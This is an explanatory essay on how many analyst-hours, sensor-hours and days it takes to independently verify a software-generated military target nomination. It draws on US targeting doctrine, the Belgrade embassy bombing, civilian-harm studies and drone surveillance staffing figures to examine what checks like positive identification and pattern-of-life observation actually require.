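# The labor cost of independently re-verifying a machine target nomination

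## What a machine target nomination is and what counts as an independent check

In a machine target nomination, software proposes a person, object or place for military staff to consider attacking. This is part of military targeting, which means deciding what to attack and with which weapon. Analysts have long found candidate targets by searching photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports, and software now does part of that search.

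Legal writers call such software an "AI decision-support system". Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, uses the term for computer tools that give people information relevant to a complex decision. Her main case is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to pick out people with suspected links to armed groups. According to the press accounts she draws on, which she warns are hard to verify, intelligence analysts reviewed the recommendations and sometimes passed them on to commanders, who made the final decision. The presence of people in the chain does not show how much checking the analysts did.

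A detection is a label, such as "truck" or "crate", that software gives an object in sensor data. A nomination also implies an answer to whose object it is and whether anyone may attack it. An analyst who confirms that a truck is a truck has settled neither question. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US military's main targeting software puts a yellow box around a detected object in live video, and how a user can go from that box to ordering a strike in the same interface.

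Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, as Queguiner explains in a review for the Red Cross's journal. Lawyers disagree about how much "feasible" requires, but the duty falls on people, and a proposal from software does not fulfill it.

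### From detection to strike

In a hypothetical case, four satellite images show trucks at the loading door of a low concrete building on the edge of a town. Software detects the trucks and labels long crates beside them. It links these detections to a phone that once belonged to an arms courier, then nominates the building as a weapons store, with coordinates and a score of 0.91. The rest of the example follows American procedure because the United States has released a good deal of its targeting doctrine.

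Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the building enters the process as a "target development nomination", which is little more than a request to start work. American staffs also use "nomination" much later, when a commander puts forward an already approved target for a particular period of attacks. A machine nomination is the first kind. Because "nominated" in a record could have either meaning, a reader needs to check which one the writer intended.

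A targeting analyst now opens an electronic folder on the building and fills in its location, description, function and sources. The Pentagon's DoD Cyber Exchange lists this among the duties of a "joint targeting analyst". The command's own quality-control reviewers then check the folder and return it with reasons if it falls short. If it passes, the building becomes a candidate target. Senior analysts then present the candidates to the intelligence agencies and the commander, according to the Cyber Exchange.

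The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies judge whether the evidence supports the description. The four standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. They vote on whether the building matches its description in the folder, while others judge whether attacking it is wise. The agencies normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 candidates, or 48 hours if the command can justify an expedited request.

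Vetting is optional, though. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main American manual on targeting, lets the commander choose whether to request it and advises against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards also allow a commander to skip vetting but recommend against doing so. A vote to disagree does not bind the commander. Under these rules, a building can reach a strike list without any agency outside the command having examined the evidence.

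Validation, by contrast, is compulsory. The operations staff and a legal adviser assess whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed). The lawyer makes a recommendation, and a senior officer with delegated authority, typically the head of operations, decides. The Joint Chiefs do not call the building a "target" until this point. Staffs validate it twice, once to admit it to planning and again before they clear it for attack. Between the two validations, specialists match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to its surroundings. The commander then approves a prioritized list, planners assign the building to a unit, and a crew carries out the strike.

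The process so far is for a planned attack, or "deliberate targeting". If the trucks are instead loading tonight and may leave by morning, the staff turns to "dynamic targeting", which handles targets that appear suddenly or that nobody had scheduled, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators confirm what the object is and exactly where it is during "fix", while validation, the damage estimate and approval all happen during "target". Even expedited vetting can take up to 48 hours, longer than the whole period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence in both kinds of attack but accept that staffs may know a sudden target in less detail before they strike it. One aircraft with a camera and a weapon can carry out every step from find to engage, with a much shorter approval.

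The two kinds of target differ in timing, which has little to do with the type of object. But a building stays in place, so if a staff handled a fixed weapons store as a sudden target, it is worth asking why they hurried.

### Three checks and the questions they answer

Positive identification (PID) means determining whether a target is what we think it is and whether we may lawfully attack it. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing by the US military's Joint Staff on its procedures, defines it as "reasonable certainty" that an object, specified by both function and place, is a legitimate military target. For the concrete building, that means being reasonably certain that it holds weapons and that the coordinates lead to it and not to the house next door. The definition attaches no percentage to "reasonable". The 2018 manual defines PID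 only as an identification based on observing and analyzing the target's characteristics, with no mention of law. So "PID" in a log entry may mean that someone made a legal and factual finding, or only that a sensor operator interpreted a screen that way.

In pattern-of-life observation, analysts watch a person or place long enough to learn who comes and goes, when, and what they do. At the building they might learn that armed men unload trucks after midnight, or that a family lives behind the loading door and children cross the yard at eight each morning. These facts inform the other two checks, since armed men unloading at night would support the identification, and the children's presence would change both the estimate of harm and the hour at which anyone should consider an attack.

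In collateral damage estimation, analysts work out what else a weapon would damage if it hit a given building, whom it would hurt, and whether another weapon or method could do less harm. They assess the weapon's effects on nearby homes, schools and other civilian objects, and consult the no-strike list, a register of protected places. If the risk stays high after they have tried other weapons and methods, they estimate casualties. In its 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff acknowledges that this is not an exact science and that pattern-of-life information helps.

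A collateral damage estimate largely assumes that the target has been correctly identified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) rewords the first question of the procedure to show that positive identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. Regional and other major commands set the procedures for identification. A careful damage estimate in the file is therefore not evidence that anyone established what the building was.

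### Three reviewers of one building

An independent check goes back to the raw evidence, or to evidence the software did not use, and could contradict the nomination. Three people who each sign off on the concrete building as a target may have done very different things before approving it.

Suppose a reviewer reads the software's summary, which lists four truck visits, long crates, a courier's phone and a score of 0.91. She can catch faults that are visible there, such as coordinates in the wrong district, a phone link that is three years old, or evidence that would fit a furniture warehouse just as well. This takes little time and is worth doing. But if the software mistook something else for crates, the summary repeats the mistake and she can't tell, so her review isn't an independent check, however long she spends on it.

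A colleague who reopens the four satellite images may see that the "crates" are lengths of plastic pipe, or that the trucks were parked at the neighbor's door. His check is independent of the software's labels, and that is enough for some targets, such as a rocket launcher in the open, which he can recognize by sight. But he cannot see inside a building, and if the images were taken last spring and the tenant has since moved out, his conclusion will be out of date.

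The remaining reviewer obtains new evidence. She asks for a new drone pass, looks up the current tenant and has someone question an informant. She can discover that a farm cooperative took over the lease and now keeps irrigation pipe there, which neither the summary nor the old images could have revealed. But her check can still depend on the nomination without her knowing. If the nomination has the wrong coordinates and she sends the drone there, she will get sharp new pictures of the wrong building, so she has to establish the location separately too.

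A check is independent with respect to a particular error, so asking which errors it could have caught is more precise than asking whether there was an independent check.

In the best-documented example, a person made the error, not software. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement directorate, for which it had a street address but no coordinates. An officer estimated the position from three maps, using a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate results, and chose a building about 300 meters from the right one.

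Many people then reviewed the nomination. The CIA discussed it at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the location. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in a database, a comparison Tenet called a "circular process". Others assessed collateral damage and found no sensitive sites nearby, because the databases still placed the embassy at its old address about four miles away.

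One officer did have separate information. He had no part in the targeting, but he heard of the nomination by chance and remembered reading years earlier that the headquarters was a block away. He called the task force in Naples three days before the strike and found material supporting his doubt that evening, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he called again on May 7, the aircraft were already on their way. By Tenet's account, his was the only challenge to the location, and it came from outside the review process. Additional reviewers using the same database would not have provided an independent check.

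The American vetting rules contain a partial safeguard against this. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an agency with no intelligence of its own to test the description should abstain and say why. The command may not record a missing vote as an abstention, and must tell the officer who validates the target that the agency did not answer. A vote to concur should therefore mean that the agency compared the folder with its own holdings. If every agency abstains, the building has gone through vetting without anyone there being able to check it.

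### Analyst-hours, sensor-hours and elapsed time

An independent check takes more analyst-hours, sensor-hours and elapsed time than reading a summary. An analyst-hour is one hour of work by one qualified person. A sensor-hour is one hour of one camera or other collector pointed at one place. Elapsed time is the calendar time a check takes, however many people work on it.

Some purely illustrative numbers show how these behave. Say the concrete building needs 12 analyst-hours of desk work, which several people can share, and 48 hours of continuous watching, and that the desk work has to wait for the footage. With *n* analysts at the desks, the elapsed time in hours is

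48 + 12/*n*

The check takes one analyst 60 hours, four analysts 51 and twelve analysts 49, and adding more can't bring it below 48 because the watch itself lasts two days. The desk work takes 12 analyst-hours in every case, since extra staff divide the labor without reducing it. Having someone watch the feed live adds another 48 analyst-hours, worked in shifts. A second camera on the same building may give a useful angle, but it doubles the sensor-hours to 96 and doesn't shorten the watch. If a mobile clinic uses the building on Thursdays, a watch from Monday to Wednesday will miss it with any number of cameras.

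Adding qualified analysts increases the number of folders a staff can work through in a month (the 2009 Joint Staff briefing lists a 40-hour course for damage estimation alone), but it doesn't increase the available camera time. At 48 hours a building, one camera covers 15 buildings in a 30-day month, however many analysts are waiting for the footage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 manual describes find, fix and track as the steps that rely on surveillance, and "target" and "engage" as the ones that rely on labor and decisions. It also notes that demand for collection has generally exceeded supply. Positive identification is part of "fix", so a command that hires more people for its targeting office may speed up approvals without speeding up identification.

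Records often give only one of the three units. The ten working days for vetting are elapsed time. An agency might study a folder for all ten days, or work on it for two hours and leave it in a queue for the rest.

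## Positive identification: the steps and the analyst hours

A wrong identification carries through all the later steps, and such mistakes have killed many people. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organization that works mainly for the American military. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Troops also mistake their own side for the enemy. CNA attributes 17 percent of US casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003 to friendly fire, so indifference to civilians can't fully explain misidentification.

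Larry Lewis, who wrote that report, and Andrew Ilachinski explain how CNA studies such cases in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). They pooled several thousand incidents that CNA had already examined, including cases from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, and sorted them by cause into three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. In one incident, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong place and fired on civilians and friendly forces there. Lewis and Ilachinski call this a "misassociation", an obvious danger when software links a courier's old phone to a concrete building.

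The "about half" in CNA's 2018 report is a share of casualties, while an article on the legal site Lawfare says misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, citing a study of more than 2,000 incidents. A strike that kills twenty people counts the same as a strike that kills one in a tally of incidents, but not in a tally of casualties. The two figures probably rest on the same research, so Lawfare's doesn't confirm CNA's. Neither is an error rate, because nobody has published the number of correct identifications. CNA's examples are also of soldiers and aircrew deciding under threat. Analysts preparing an attack on a building have more time, and misidentification may account for a different share of the harm from those attacks.

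Official records also miss many deaths. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the US-led coalition's war against ISIS. The coalition has admitted to 1,437 casualties, and Airwars reported many of those cases to it. A crew that mistakes a family for fighters will normally report killing fighters, so misidentification is probably one of the errors that official records miss most often. That is a guess, and the public data don't show the size of any undercount.

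### Standards of certainty

Each US combatant command (a large regional or functional headquarters, such as Central Command) sets its own procedure for reaching "reasonable certainty". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction made identification an inherent responsibility of nearly everyone involved, from commanders and intelligence analysts to weapons operators.

In the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, the first question of a damage estimate was "Can I PID [positively identify] the object I want to affect?" By 2015 it was "Has PID of the target been established?", which an estimator can answer by checking that someone else has identified the target. Anyone auditing a strike therefore needs the command's own procedure and the name of the person who made the identification.

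Presidents have sometimes set a stricter standard. Under guidance that President Obama approved in 2013 for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. Like "reasonable certainty", the phrase has no percentage attached. Because the guidance covered only those strikes, a spokesman's statement that American forces require near certainty may not be true of every campaign.

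A software score may not be the probability that a nomination is correct. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the London defense think tank RUSI, argues that analysts and commanders have to understand how a model arrived at both the target and the certainty. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 buildings, 20 of them weapons stores, and a tool recognizes 90 percent of the stores but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. It nominates 18 real stores and about 100 other buildings, so only about 15 percent of its nominations are correct. An analyst who doesn't know how rare weapons stores are, or what the score was tested against, can't turn a score of 0.91 into the probability that a particular building is a weapons store.

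### The work on one building

An analyst first has to show that the coordinates, the address and the building in the photographs are all the same place, using a source that the nominator didn't use. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, only certified analysts may provide precise aimpoints, and the database entry includes the analyst's name, the source images, the likely error in feet and the name of a quality controller. An auditor can use this entry to confirm that the point was measured well, but a well-measured point can still be on the wrong building, as happened in Belgrade.

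Determining the building's function will usually take the longest. The analyst has to state what the enemy does in the building and describe the place well enough to tell it from its neighbors. If the analyst can't determine the function, the default is to treat the building as a no-strike object. The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing lists "facilities whose functionality is unknown" in the same no-strike category as houses, hotels and markets.

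When the target is a person, the equivalent work is establishing identity. The Joint Chiefs sensibly require analysts to treat an online account as a separate target until they are reasonably certain that it belongs to a particular individual, since one person, several people or an organization might be behind it. The same caution applies to phones, since a courier, for example, may have sold his.

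Some targets need much less work. The Joint Chiefs don't require this stage of development, or vetting, for military units, personnel and equipment whose function is obvious from what they are. A rocket launcher in a field might take an analyst a few minutes.

Next, the analyst has to find out when somebody last observed what the database entry describes. Each written entry in the American database carries a "date of last information", but the Joint Chiefs define this as the date when someone created or revised the entry. An analyst who rewords an old description can therefore give it a new date without having learned anything new about the building.

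Each command must set its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind a listed target. A target that passes the limit comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, images used for a damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but a footnote adds that this implies no such standard for updating the intelligence databases. A target folder can therefore contain a month-old photograph of a building and a ten-year-old account of what the building is used for. An outdated record of that kind reportedly led to the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran.

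Old evidence is hard to avoid in a large campaign. According to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), the scale of the American strikes on Iran in 2026 was possible only because staffs had compiled decades of data. In such a campaign, analysts do much of the identification work years before the attack, and in the week of the attack they have to find out what has changed. Vetting adds a small delay, because nobody may update a folder's target intelligence while the agencies are considering it.

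After that the analyst should look for evidence against the nomination. One way is to list what they would expect to see if the building were a furniture warehouse (deliveries in office hours, a listed phone number, customers) and then look for those things. The American rules don't require this. The database has a field for "intelligence gaps", meaning what the analysts don't know about the target, but vetting doesn't require an entry, so a folder can be complete without any recorded doubts. If the analyst leaves the field for the information's reliability blank, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged", and a later reader can't tell whether the analyst made that judgment or skipped the field.

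Comparing sources means tracing each item back to its original source. Suppose the folder on the building lists an informant's report, a database entry, two intelligence summaries and the satellite images. If the entry and both summaries go back to the informant, the folder contains two independent sources, not five. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to document all their sources, including drone video and battlefield reports that never got a serial number, so the tracing is possible, but it is slow when one summary cites another.

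Last, a second person reviews the evidence again, preferably looking at the images before the software's label, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends. In formal vetting, each agency votes on the description within its own intelligence discipline. The imagery agency's vote to concur may cover the trucks and crates but not the phone, so an auditor should find out which agencies, if any, examined the inference that connects them.

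### Published times and an assumed range

Neither the US military nor NATO appears to have published how many analyst-hours it takes to identify one target. Training times are easier to find; the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, for instance, lists a 24-hour course on entering data in the target database. The services also acknowledge that they are short of people. DVIDS's *Modernizing Army Target Development*, by Army writers, concedes "persistent gaps" in the capacity to develop individual targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) requires the intelligence chief at an air operations center to identify shortfalls in analysis and submit a yearly request for help from units elsewhere.

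The vetting timetable allows ten working days for about 20 candidates. If an agency put one analyst on the batch full time, at eight hours a day, that analyst would have about four hours for each target. Four agencies doing the same would use about 16 analyst-hours per target. Nobody has published how many people the agencies actually assign, so these figures are estimates that assume one analyst per agency.

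The nearest thing to a published figure for the whole job is an estimate from Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting. He said that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, or 60 to 120 officer-days per target, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that 20 to 30 officers need about 300 days to reach around 200 targets, or 30 to 45 officer-days each. His estimates range over a factor of four, and both presumably include finding the targets as well as checking them.

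Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes that before the new software, his people spent "like 3 percent" of their time on analysis and the other 97 percent getting the data together. This is an offhand remark by someone who championed the software, and nobody seems to have timed it. If the same share applied to Mimran's 30 to 120 officer-days, or 240 to 960 hours at eight hours a day, analysis would take about 7 to 29 hours per target.

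Multiplying two rough estimates from different militaries gives an uncertain result, but it is a plausible size for the steps above. The table gives an assumed range for one building, once someone has gathered the existing material. The low figures are for an isolated site with recent images and an obvious use, and the high figures are for a building in a town where the building's use is disputed. Both exclude vetting by outside agencies and new drone surveillance.

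| Step | Assumed analyst-hours | Effect of software |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the location | 0.5–2 | Shortens most of it |
| Establish function or identity | 3–16 | Shortens the reading but not the judgment |
| Date the evidence | 0.5–3 | Shortens the sorting, can't supply anything newer |
| Look for evidence against | 1–6 | Shortens the search of existing files |
| Trace and compare sources | 1–5 | Shortens it where records name their origins |
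| Second person's review | 1–4 | Shortens it little if she returns to the evidence |
| Total | 7–36 | |

These hours apply to planned attacks. Odom, a retired brigadier general, reports in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that US Army divisions in exercises uniformly drop their planned targeting on the day and strike what they find. Odom adds that the divisions don't keep separate damage assessments for planned and unplanned targets, so they can't tell which process produced which results. They therefore also can't learn whether the extra hours of preparation improved identification.

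### Which hours software saves

Other accounts are consistent with Cukor's complaint about gathering data. In 2019 the US Army told industry that target development was slow because the information was spread across many databases with different security rules, and people had to intervene to access it (Tressel, 2019, *Army releases RFI for long-range fires intelligence support*). CSIS describes analysts consulting several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. The Maven software puts those sources on one map and automates tasks such as counting vehicles.

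Even simple programs can save analysts time. Tyler's *AFCENT innovates Targeting Ops, saving time with new ideas* describes two scripts that a sergeant wrote for the US Air Force's targeting staff in Qatar. One takes minutes to check the format of a finished product, which could take a whole day by hand. The other extracts the coordinates that analysts used to copy out of reports one at a time. All the new tools together save about one 12-hour workday a week, so either the staff produces very few products or a check rarely took a whole day. The savings are in formatting and copying, and the sergeant's stated aim was to let analysts concentrate on the content.

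Cukor's percentages also put a limit on what faster gathering can achieve. Suppose a folder used to take 100 hours, of which 97 went on gathering and 3 on analysis. If software makes the gathering *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.03 + 0.97/*k*)

If gathering were ten times faster, the folder would take 12.7 hours, about an eightfold gain. If gathering were instant, the folder would still take 3 hours of analysis, about a 33-fold gain. Any further gain would require faster analysis.

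Some claims for Maven may go past that point. CSIS cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognizes objects in images. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster and the 100-hour folder takes two hours, so at least a third of the old analysis time would have gone too. Perhaps the official meant elapsed time, which a staff can also cut by putting more people on a target at once, or perhaps Cukor's 3 percent is too low. A figure like 50 is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the work got shorter.

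According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor. That may be right, but CSIS doesn't report the number of wrong identifications before or after the software was used, which would be needed to confirm it.

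The best argument for the software is that it could make identification more careful. If a staff handles the same number of targets as before but gathers its data in a tenth of the time, it has most of its old hours free for checking. The commander decides whether to spend those hours on checking or on more targets. If gathering became instant and nominations rose to 33 times their previous number, the same staff would still have three hours to check each target, as before. Any further increase in nominations would reduce that time.

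Analysts probably also did some checking while they gathered information. An analyst who copies coordinates out of a report by hand may notice that the report is four years old, or that two databases put the same office on different streets. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had read something years earlier and went looking for it. A tool that delivers the merged result saves analysts time but removes these chances to notice problems, unless its designers make it display dates and disagreements between sources.

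Software saves analysts less time when they have to establish what a building is used for and whether the evidence is current. A language model can read every report on the concrete building in a minute or so, and an analyst can ask it to make the best case that the place is a furniture warehouse. This may turn up a lease or an old photograph that a tired analyst would have missed. But if nobody has reported on the inside of the building, the analyst still has to decide whether trucks and crates are enough evidence. Software can also sort the file by date instantly and show that the newest item is eight months old, but somebody still has to go and look at the building to find out whether its use has changed.

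## Pattern-of-life observation: sensor hours and elapsed days

Checking a target usually means sending a drone with a video camera, and a single observation is rarely enough. A picture taken on Tuesday morning can show that trucks still stop at the concrete building, but somebody has to watch through a night to find out whether a family sleeps there, and on a Friday to find out what happens on Fridays.

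### What the watchers record

Video analysts log who arrives and leaves, when, in which vehicle and carrying what. American strike cells, the control rooms that direct most air attacks, record the people they have seen at a building in a shorthand called the "slant". It lists the number of men, women and children in that order, so "4/1/3" means four men, one woman and three children. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation based on 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths, quotes chat logs that use this notation. A useful log also covers nights, when lights or people sleeping on a roof reveal residents, and days when routines change, such as prayer days and school days.

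Special operations forces also follow people who leave a watched site. Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), in *Employing ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), describe how task forces in Iraq and Afghanistan kept cameras on one site or person around the clock, tracked the cars that left and noted every place and person the driver visited. They write that after enough hours, analysts could recognize a man by his walk, his companions or the way he parked. All three were serving officers arguing for more drones, and they give no examples of the method going wrong. One risk is that every house where the driver stops can fall under suspicion too.

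Counting people at the door leaves a gap. If *A* people have gone in since the watch began and *D* have come out, the number inside is

*N* = *N*₀ + *A* − *D*

where *N*₀ is the number who were there at the start. The camera supplies *A* and *D* but not *N*₀. When eight people have come out and only five have gone in, at least three must have been inside to begin with, but that is only a minimum. An infant, or a grandmother who can't manage the stairs, may not cross the doorway all week.

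In January 2017 a drone crew in East Mosul attacked a building they believed held four ISIS fighters. Three families were sheltering inside, and the military later accepted that eight civilians had died. Khan lists other ways people stay out of sight: under trees, under the tarpaulins that shade cars and market stalls, asleep indoors during the day in Ramadan, or crowded into one house for safety. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in 37 percent of the credible cases at the sites the Times visited, and in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries there. The reporters needed survivors or witnesses to reconstruct a strike, so those shares may not hold for the whole campaign.

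### Why a weekly routine takes a week to see

If a brief event happens at the same time every week and the watchers don't know when, a continuous watch of *h* hours, up to a full week (168 hours), has an *h*/168 chance of catching it. An eight-hour watch has a 5 percent chance and a two-day watch has a 29 percent chance. Adding cameras or analysts doesn't change *h*.

A week of observation includes only one Friday, so the analyst can't tell whether a dozen visitors that day came for a weekly gathering or a wedding. It takes two weeks to see a weekly event repeat. Irregular visits take longer to detect. If relatives visit at random on one day in ten, the chance of missing them in *d* days of observation is 0.9 to the power *d*, which is 48 percent after one week, 23 percent after two and about 5 percent after four.

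Routines also change, often because of the war. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three ISIS staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. Survivors told Khan that some 200 villagers had walked to four houses at the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to escape the fighting. Drones had been overhead for weeks, which reassured the villagers because they thought the coalition knew they were there. Khan found that more than 120 people died, while the military's investigation accepted between 7 and 24 civilian deaths. A month was long enough to see the routine, so either nobody was watching those houses at night or somebody saw people gathering and took them for fighters.

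Analysts' knowledge of a routine also goes out of date, and it can't rule out a passerby. In more than half of the cases that the military judged credible, one or two civilians entered the target area after the crew had fired. An earlier week of observation can help a planner choose the safest hour, but the crew still has to look again on the day of the strike.

In practice, during the war against ISIS, staffs often filmed planned targets for weeks or months, according to Khan, but most strikes were dynamic, and analysts sometimes relied on "collateral scans" as short as 11 seconds. Before one strike at Tabqa, in Syria, they had a minute of video of a supposed headquarters in a crowded neighborhood. An 11-second scan can show that nobody was in the street during that time, but not who lives there. An auditor who finds "pattern of life" in a strike log should therefore ask for the start and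 end times of the footage.

### What one continuous watch costs

The US Air Force measures continuous surveillance in orbits, also called combat air patrols. One orbit keeps one aircraft over a place 24 hours a day, seven days a week, which commonly takes four aircraft. RAND's *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a study for the Air Force, puts the full staff of an orbit at up to 192 people. Of these, 49 fly the aircraft remotely and run the mission, 59 launch, land and maintain the aircraft near the war, and 84 turn sensor data into intelligence. The last group includes 30 video analysts and 23 analysts of intercepted signals. Four Reaper drones with their sensors cost $53.5 million at the time.

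The figure of 192 is a maximum that allows for shifts, leave and illness, and orbits run from the same base share some staff. The official video crew was seven people per shift, which around the clock comes to 1,176 analyst-hours a week, or about 39 hours for each of the 30 analysts. RAND found that in practice a shift usually had three or four people, including one who watched the screen continuously, one who talked to the pilot and the ground unit, and a supervisor. The table uses this smaller crew and leaves out pilots, mechanics and signals analysts.

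| Continuous watch on one building | Sensor-hours | Video crew's analyst-hours | Chance of catching a brief weekly event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 | 24–32 | 5% |
| 2 days | 48 | 144–192 | 29% |
| 1 week | 168 | 504–672 | 100% |
| 4 weeks | 672 | 2,016–2,688 | 100%, four times over |

A week of live watching therefore takes at least 14 times as many analyst-hours as the most demanding desk identification, assuming desk identifications take 7 to 36 hours. At one week per building, one orbit can cover about four buildings a month.

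Giving each analyst several screens would save labor, and security companies do it routinely. RAND looked for evidence on how well it works and found British experiments from the 1970s, when the Home Office wanted to know how many prison cameras one guard could monitor. Researchers mixed staged suspicious incidents, such as prisoners paying unusual attention to a wall, with ordinary activity. Observers caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 percent with four or nine, and 64 percent or fewer with sixteen. Their performance also fell in the second hour. The observers knew some of what to look for, which an analyst watching an unfamiliar household may not.

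Other staffing figures from those years don't quite match. The Washington Times (2010) reported that General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he needed 19 analysts for the video from a single Predator, an older drone. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) gives a video crew of 30 and four aircraft, the same as RAND. Cartwright may have left out the people who cover for leave and illness. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that at the end of 2011 the Air Force was flying more than 50 drones around the clock and training about 2,000 more analysts.

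These are historical figures for drones over countries where the enemy could rarely shoot them down. Nothing as detailed seems to be public for the 2020s. The labor had not disappeared by 2021. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) found that routine tasks still kept Air Force analysts from broader work.

Surveillance takes more flight-hours when targets are far from an air base. The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, published in 2015 with a set of leaked documents known as the Drone Papers, draws on a Pentagon study of surveillance over Yemen and Somalia. In Iraq, more than 80 percent of raids and strikes were within 150 kilometers of an air base. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometers from the base in Djibouti, and those in Somalia could be more than 1,000. Aircraft could spend half their flying time in transit,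 so a week over one building would take about 336 flight-hours. *Firing Blind* also reports that the special operations command chronically fell short of its own minimum number of orbits over Yemen and had never met the minimum over Somalia. A slide from the same study, published by The Intercept as *Small Footprint Operations 2/13*, lists the "near certainty" standard among the things that increased the surveillance workload. The command therefore had to meet a stricter standard with fewer hours of video than it thought it needed.

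Published surveillance hours for a single target are rare. The best-known figure, which Flynn and colleagues take from a trade magazine, is more than 600 hours for the 2006 strike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. That is 25 days of one orbit, or a little over eight days of the three orbits they recommend for the last phase of an operation. Three or four video analysts per shift would require 1,800 to 2,400 analyst-hours. Information from prisoners, informants and intercepted calls guided the drone surveillance. Most of the effort went into finding a man in hiding by watching the people around him, so checking a fixed building should take much less.

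Flynn and colleagues also accept the unpopular consequence that, when drones are scarce, some units will get none, which they prefer to giving every unit too few hours to learn anything.

### Substitutes for live watching

Analysts can use existing records to avoid the wait for new observation. If a drone filmed the concrete building for a week last month, an analyst who plays the video at eight times normal speed can review it in 21 hours without a new flight. But an ordinary drone camera films only where someone points it, and before a new nomination it was probably pointed somewhere else.

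Old images can still be decisive. In November 2016 a special operations task force bombed a walled compound north of Raqqa that it believed was an explosives factory. Task force operators had seen white bags there, and trucks from the compound had stopped at ISIS checkpoints. Khan reports that reviewers later looked at a six-month time lapse and concluded that the place was more likely a cotton gin. The task force still called it a legitimate target, arguing that ISIS controlled most of Syria's cotton. Most of those images presumably existed before the strike. Reviewing them then would have taken some analyst-hours but no sensor time, and they could have contradicted the identification.

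Wide-area cameras depend less on luck because they film a whole district at once. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began to put on Reapers in 2011, covered several square kilometers at two frames per second, compared with 30 frames per second for ordinary drone video. Its successor was meant to cover more than 100 square kilometers. If the recording is kept, an analyst can choose a building afterward and trace a car back to where it started. The low frame rate makes it harder to follow one person through a crowd, and roofs still hide people. According to RAND, the full picture was too large to send to analysts live, so the plan was to send selected parts of it.

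These cameras led to some alarming staffing forecasts. Cartwright said one Predator with the new sensors would need 2,000 analysts. RAND multiplied 3,900 expected windows by 30 analysts and got 117,000, about a third of the active-duty Air Force, but called the result a fictitious "scare number". In 2013 the Air Force's intelligence chief told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need more than 100,000 by 2015, which he said wasn't going to happen. All these forecasts assume that people watch everything live, whereas re-checking one nomination requires only one window.

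In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up. The estimate has no published calculation behind it, but even if it is several times too high, software has to do the searching. The estimate has little bearing on the cost of checking one building, which appears in very few of those images.

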